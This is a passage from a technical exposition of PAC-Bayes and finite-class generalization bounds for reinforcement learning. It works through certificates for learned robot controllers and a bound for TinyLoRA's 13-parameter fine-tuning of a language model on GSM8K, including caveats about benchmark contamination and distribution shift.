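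Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalizes. They are right if the uniform bound has to be the whole explanation. Negrea and colleagues instead apply the uniform bound to the surrogate and separately bound the surrogate's distance from the original. They do this for linear regression with more features than data points, where the surrogate is the solution the algorithm would have found without label noise. For a large network trained by reinforcement learning, someone would still have to find a suitable surrogate and bound its distance from the real policy.

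### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds include a penalty for how far training moves from a starting point, instead of a term for the size of the policy class. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning theorists' term for guarantees of this kind, and "Bayes" refers to the method's use of a prior and a posterior. The prior P₀ is a probability distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing the sample. The posterior P is a distribution over policies that training chooses afterwards. To act, the agent draws a policy from P.

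Let the cost be 1 minus the return. In the version that Majumdar and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior P satisfies

true cost(P) ≤ sample cost(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ).

Here, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and both costs are averages over policies drawn from P. The proof is short:

1. For one fixed policy, let k be the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are the policy's sample cost and true cost. For N of at least 8, the expected value of exp(Nk) over samples is at most 2√N.
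2. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from P₀. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most 2√N/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any function f and any P, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P₀. With f = Nk, the average of k under P is at most [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N. This holds for all P at once, so training may choose P after seeing the data.
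4. The coin divergence is convex and at least twice the squared difference between the two costs, which gives the square root.

If Π is finite, the prior is uniform and P puts all its weight on one policy, then KL(P‖P₀) = ln|Π| and the bound matches the finite-class bound, apart from a small logarithmic term. A prior that puts more weight on some policies has the same effect as giving them larger shares of δ.

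For neural networks, the usual choice is a normal distribution over the weights. If the prior and posterior have the same standard deviation s in every direction and their centres are a distance D apart, the divergence is D²/(2s²), however many weights there are. With s = 0.1 and D = 1, the divergence is 50, so 2,000 draws give a bound of 0.12 at δ = 0.05. The difficulty is that the policy must still work with noisy weights. In a network with a million weights, noise of this size moves the weight vector by a distance of about 100, a hundred times as far as training moved its centre.

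*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from experiments with one-step problems that the approach is most useful when the policy class is large but the good policies are close together.

### Certificates for learned controllers

Majumdar and colleagues trained robot controllers by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound directly. They computed the final guarantees using the coin divergence from the proof, which gives a tighter bound than the square-root form when failures are rare. Each guarantee in the table holds with probability 0.99 over the training sample.

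| Task | Policies | Training draws | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle among obstacles | 50 | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Same task | 50 | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Same task | 10 real-valued parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects | Neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone among obstacles | 100 | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

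The neural network in the grasping task is the most relevant case, and its guarantee is not vacuous. But training changed only three layers on top of a fixed image network, and the prior already encoded the sensible strategy of grasping near the object's centre. The PAC-Bayes policy succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects, and the same architecture trained without the PAC-Bayes term succeeded on 78.0%, a small difference for a test of this size. The test also gives a stronger guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound, though it needs extra objects. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 82.0% result implies a true success rate of at least about 77% with 99% confidence.

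These robots had independent training environments, and the designers could run any policy in all of them. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for data from long trajectories were numerically vacuous when the discount factor was close to 1. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin et al., 2025) improves on them with a concentration inequality for Markov chains. The inequality limits how much each transition can affect the average return and multiplies that limit by the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state is almost independent of the starting state.

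For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the squared effects of all transitions in T long episodes add up to about 50/T. Treating each episode as one draw with returns up to 100 gives 10,000/T instead. The new bound is therefore better if the chain mixes in far fewer than 200 steps. Zitouni and colleagues report non-vacuous certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. Their theorem assumes a single data-collecting policy and clipped importance weights. It covers dependence within an episode, but not dependence between batches when earlier batches determine which policy collects the next one.

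Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, avoid that problem by using fresh episodes from a policy that has finished training. They divide these episodes into portions and use what they learn from one portion as the prior for the next. Each stage only has to bound how much the new loss exceeds a fixed fraction of the previous one, and this difference varies less than the loss itself. They report certificates tight enough for practical use in several simulated walking tasks, with better results for more skilled policies. Since the method needs new episodes, it is closer to held-out testing than to a guarantee from training data alone.

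### Thirteen trained parameters

Another way to make the bound useful is to train very few parameters and keep the rest of the model fixed. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its method, TinyLoRA, keeps the original 7.6 billion weights fixed and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is built from fixed random matrices, and training changes only the few numbers that set how much of each random matrix to add. Many layers share these numbers, so there can be as few as one trained parameter.

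One experiment trained a model on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school-level word problems, with a reward for exactly matching the right answer. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. The finite-class bound is the same for both training methods.

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each make 208 bits, so the class has at most 2²⁰⁸ policies and ln|Π| is 144.2. With N = 7,500 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is

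√( (144.2 + 3.7) / 15,000 ) = 0.099.

| Trained parameters | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points |
| 13 | 9.9 points |
| 120 | 30 points |
| 1,352 | 100 points |
| 10,000 | 272 points |
| All 7.6 billion | 237,000 points |

With 13 parameters, the trained model's accuracy on new problems is within 9.9 points of its accuracy on the training problems, if the premises hold. Training accuracy has to be measured by running the final model on all 7,500 training problems, not taken from the training logs. If it were 91%, the bound would guarantee about 81% on new problems.

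The paper gives two figures for the untrained model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results table. The table lists 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. A guarantee of 81% would show that training helped if the starting point was 76%, but not if it was 88.2%. Reducing the bound to 3 points would take about 82,000 problems.

Related work applies the same idea to whole language models by compressing them during or after training. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a bound that grows with the number of bits in a model's compressed form. The bounds are often tighter for larger models, which can compress well despite their size. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that the models with such guarantees produced poor text, partly because the earlier bounds counted whole documents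 as data points, which left few data points. By counting individual tokens instead, it obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. These bounds apply to text prediction, not returns. TinyLoRA's larger models likewise needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance, so a bound based on the number of trained parameters can also improve as the fixed model grows.

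### What the 13-parameter bound leaves out

The calculation treats the policy class as given, but Morris and colleagues chose parts of it by experiment. They compared different numbers of parameters, ways of sharing them between layers, and ranks for the correction. Each combination defines a different class. They also tried seven learning rates, which don't change the class and add nothing to the bound.

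Accounting for the architecture search raises the bound only slightly if someone lists the options in advance. A thousand possible designs add ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the logarithm and raise the bound from 9.9 to 10.2 points. Allowing any 32-bit seed for the random matrices, instead of a thousand designs, raises it to 10.6. The unlisted part of the search is harder to account for. Researchers have used GSM8K since 2021, and methods that did badly on it were less likely to become the starting point for TinyLoRA.

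The fixed model creates a more serious gap. The bound requires that the class not depend on the training sample, but here the class includes 7.6 billion weights that someone else trained earlier. GSM8K was public for years before Qwen2.5 appeared, so that earlier training may have included the sample. If the base model had memorised the answers to all 7,500 problems, every policy near it would score almost 100% on the sample, whatever its accuracy on new problems, and the bound would fail even with no parameters trained on top of it.

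The theorem still holds if the base model learned from other word problems of the same kind, which just makes it a better starting point. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar examples, and their Llama models, which come from a different developer, improved much less with tiny updates. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether a base model saw only similar problems or the same ones. Using problems written after the base model's training ended would settle this, because the model can't have seen them.

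Finally, the guarantee applies only to new problems from the same source as GSM8K. In a separate experiment, training 13 parameters on hard competition problems raised the same model's score on MATH500 from 64.6% to 74.6%. This is encouraging, but the evidence for it is the MATH500 test, not the guarantee, and Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics.

Majumdar and colleagues guarantee performance under changed conditions by assuming a limit on how much the conditions change. They trained their simulated vehicle among mostly small obstacles and assumed that the KL divergence from the training distribution to the new one was at most 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, they could guarantee 80.3% success under any change within that limit. They measured 91.8% success for one such change, to larger obstacles. For a language model, someone would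 have to supply a similar limit on how far users' questions differ from the training problems. If users ask even a few questions of a kind that the training distribution never produces, the divergence is infinite and this guarantee no longer applies.
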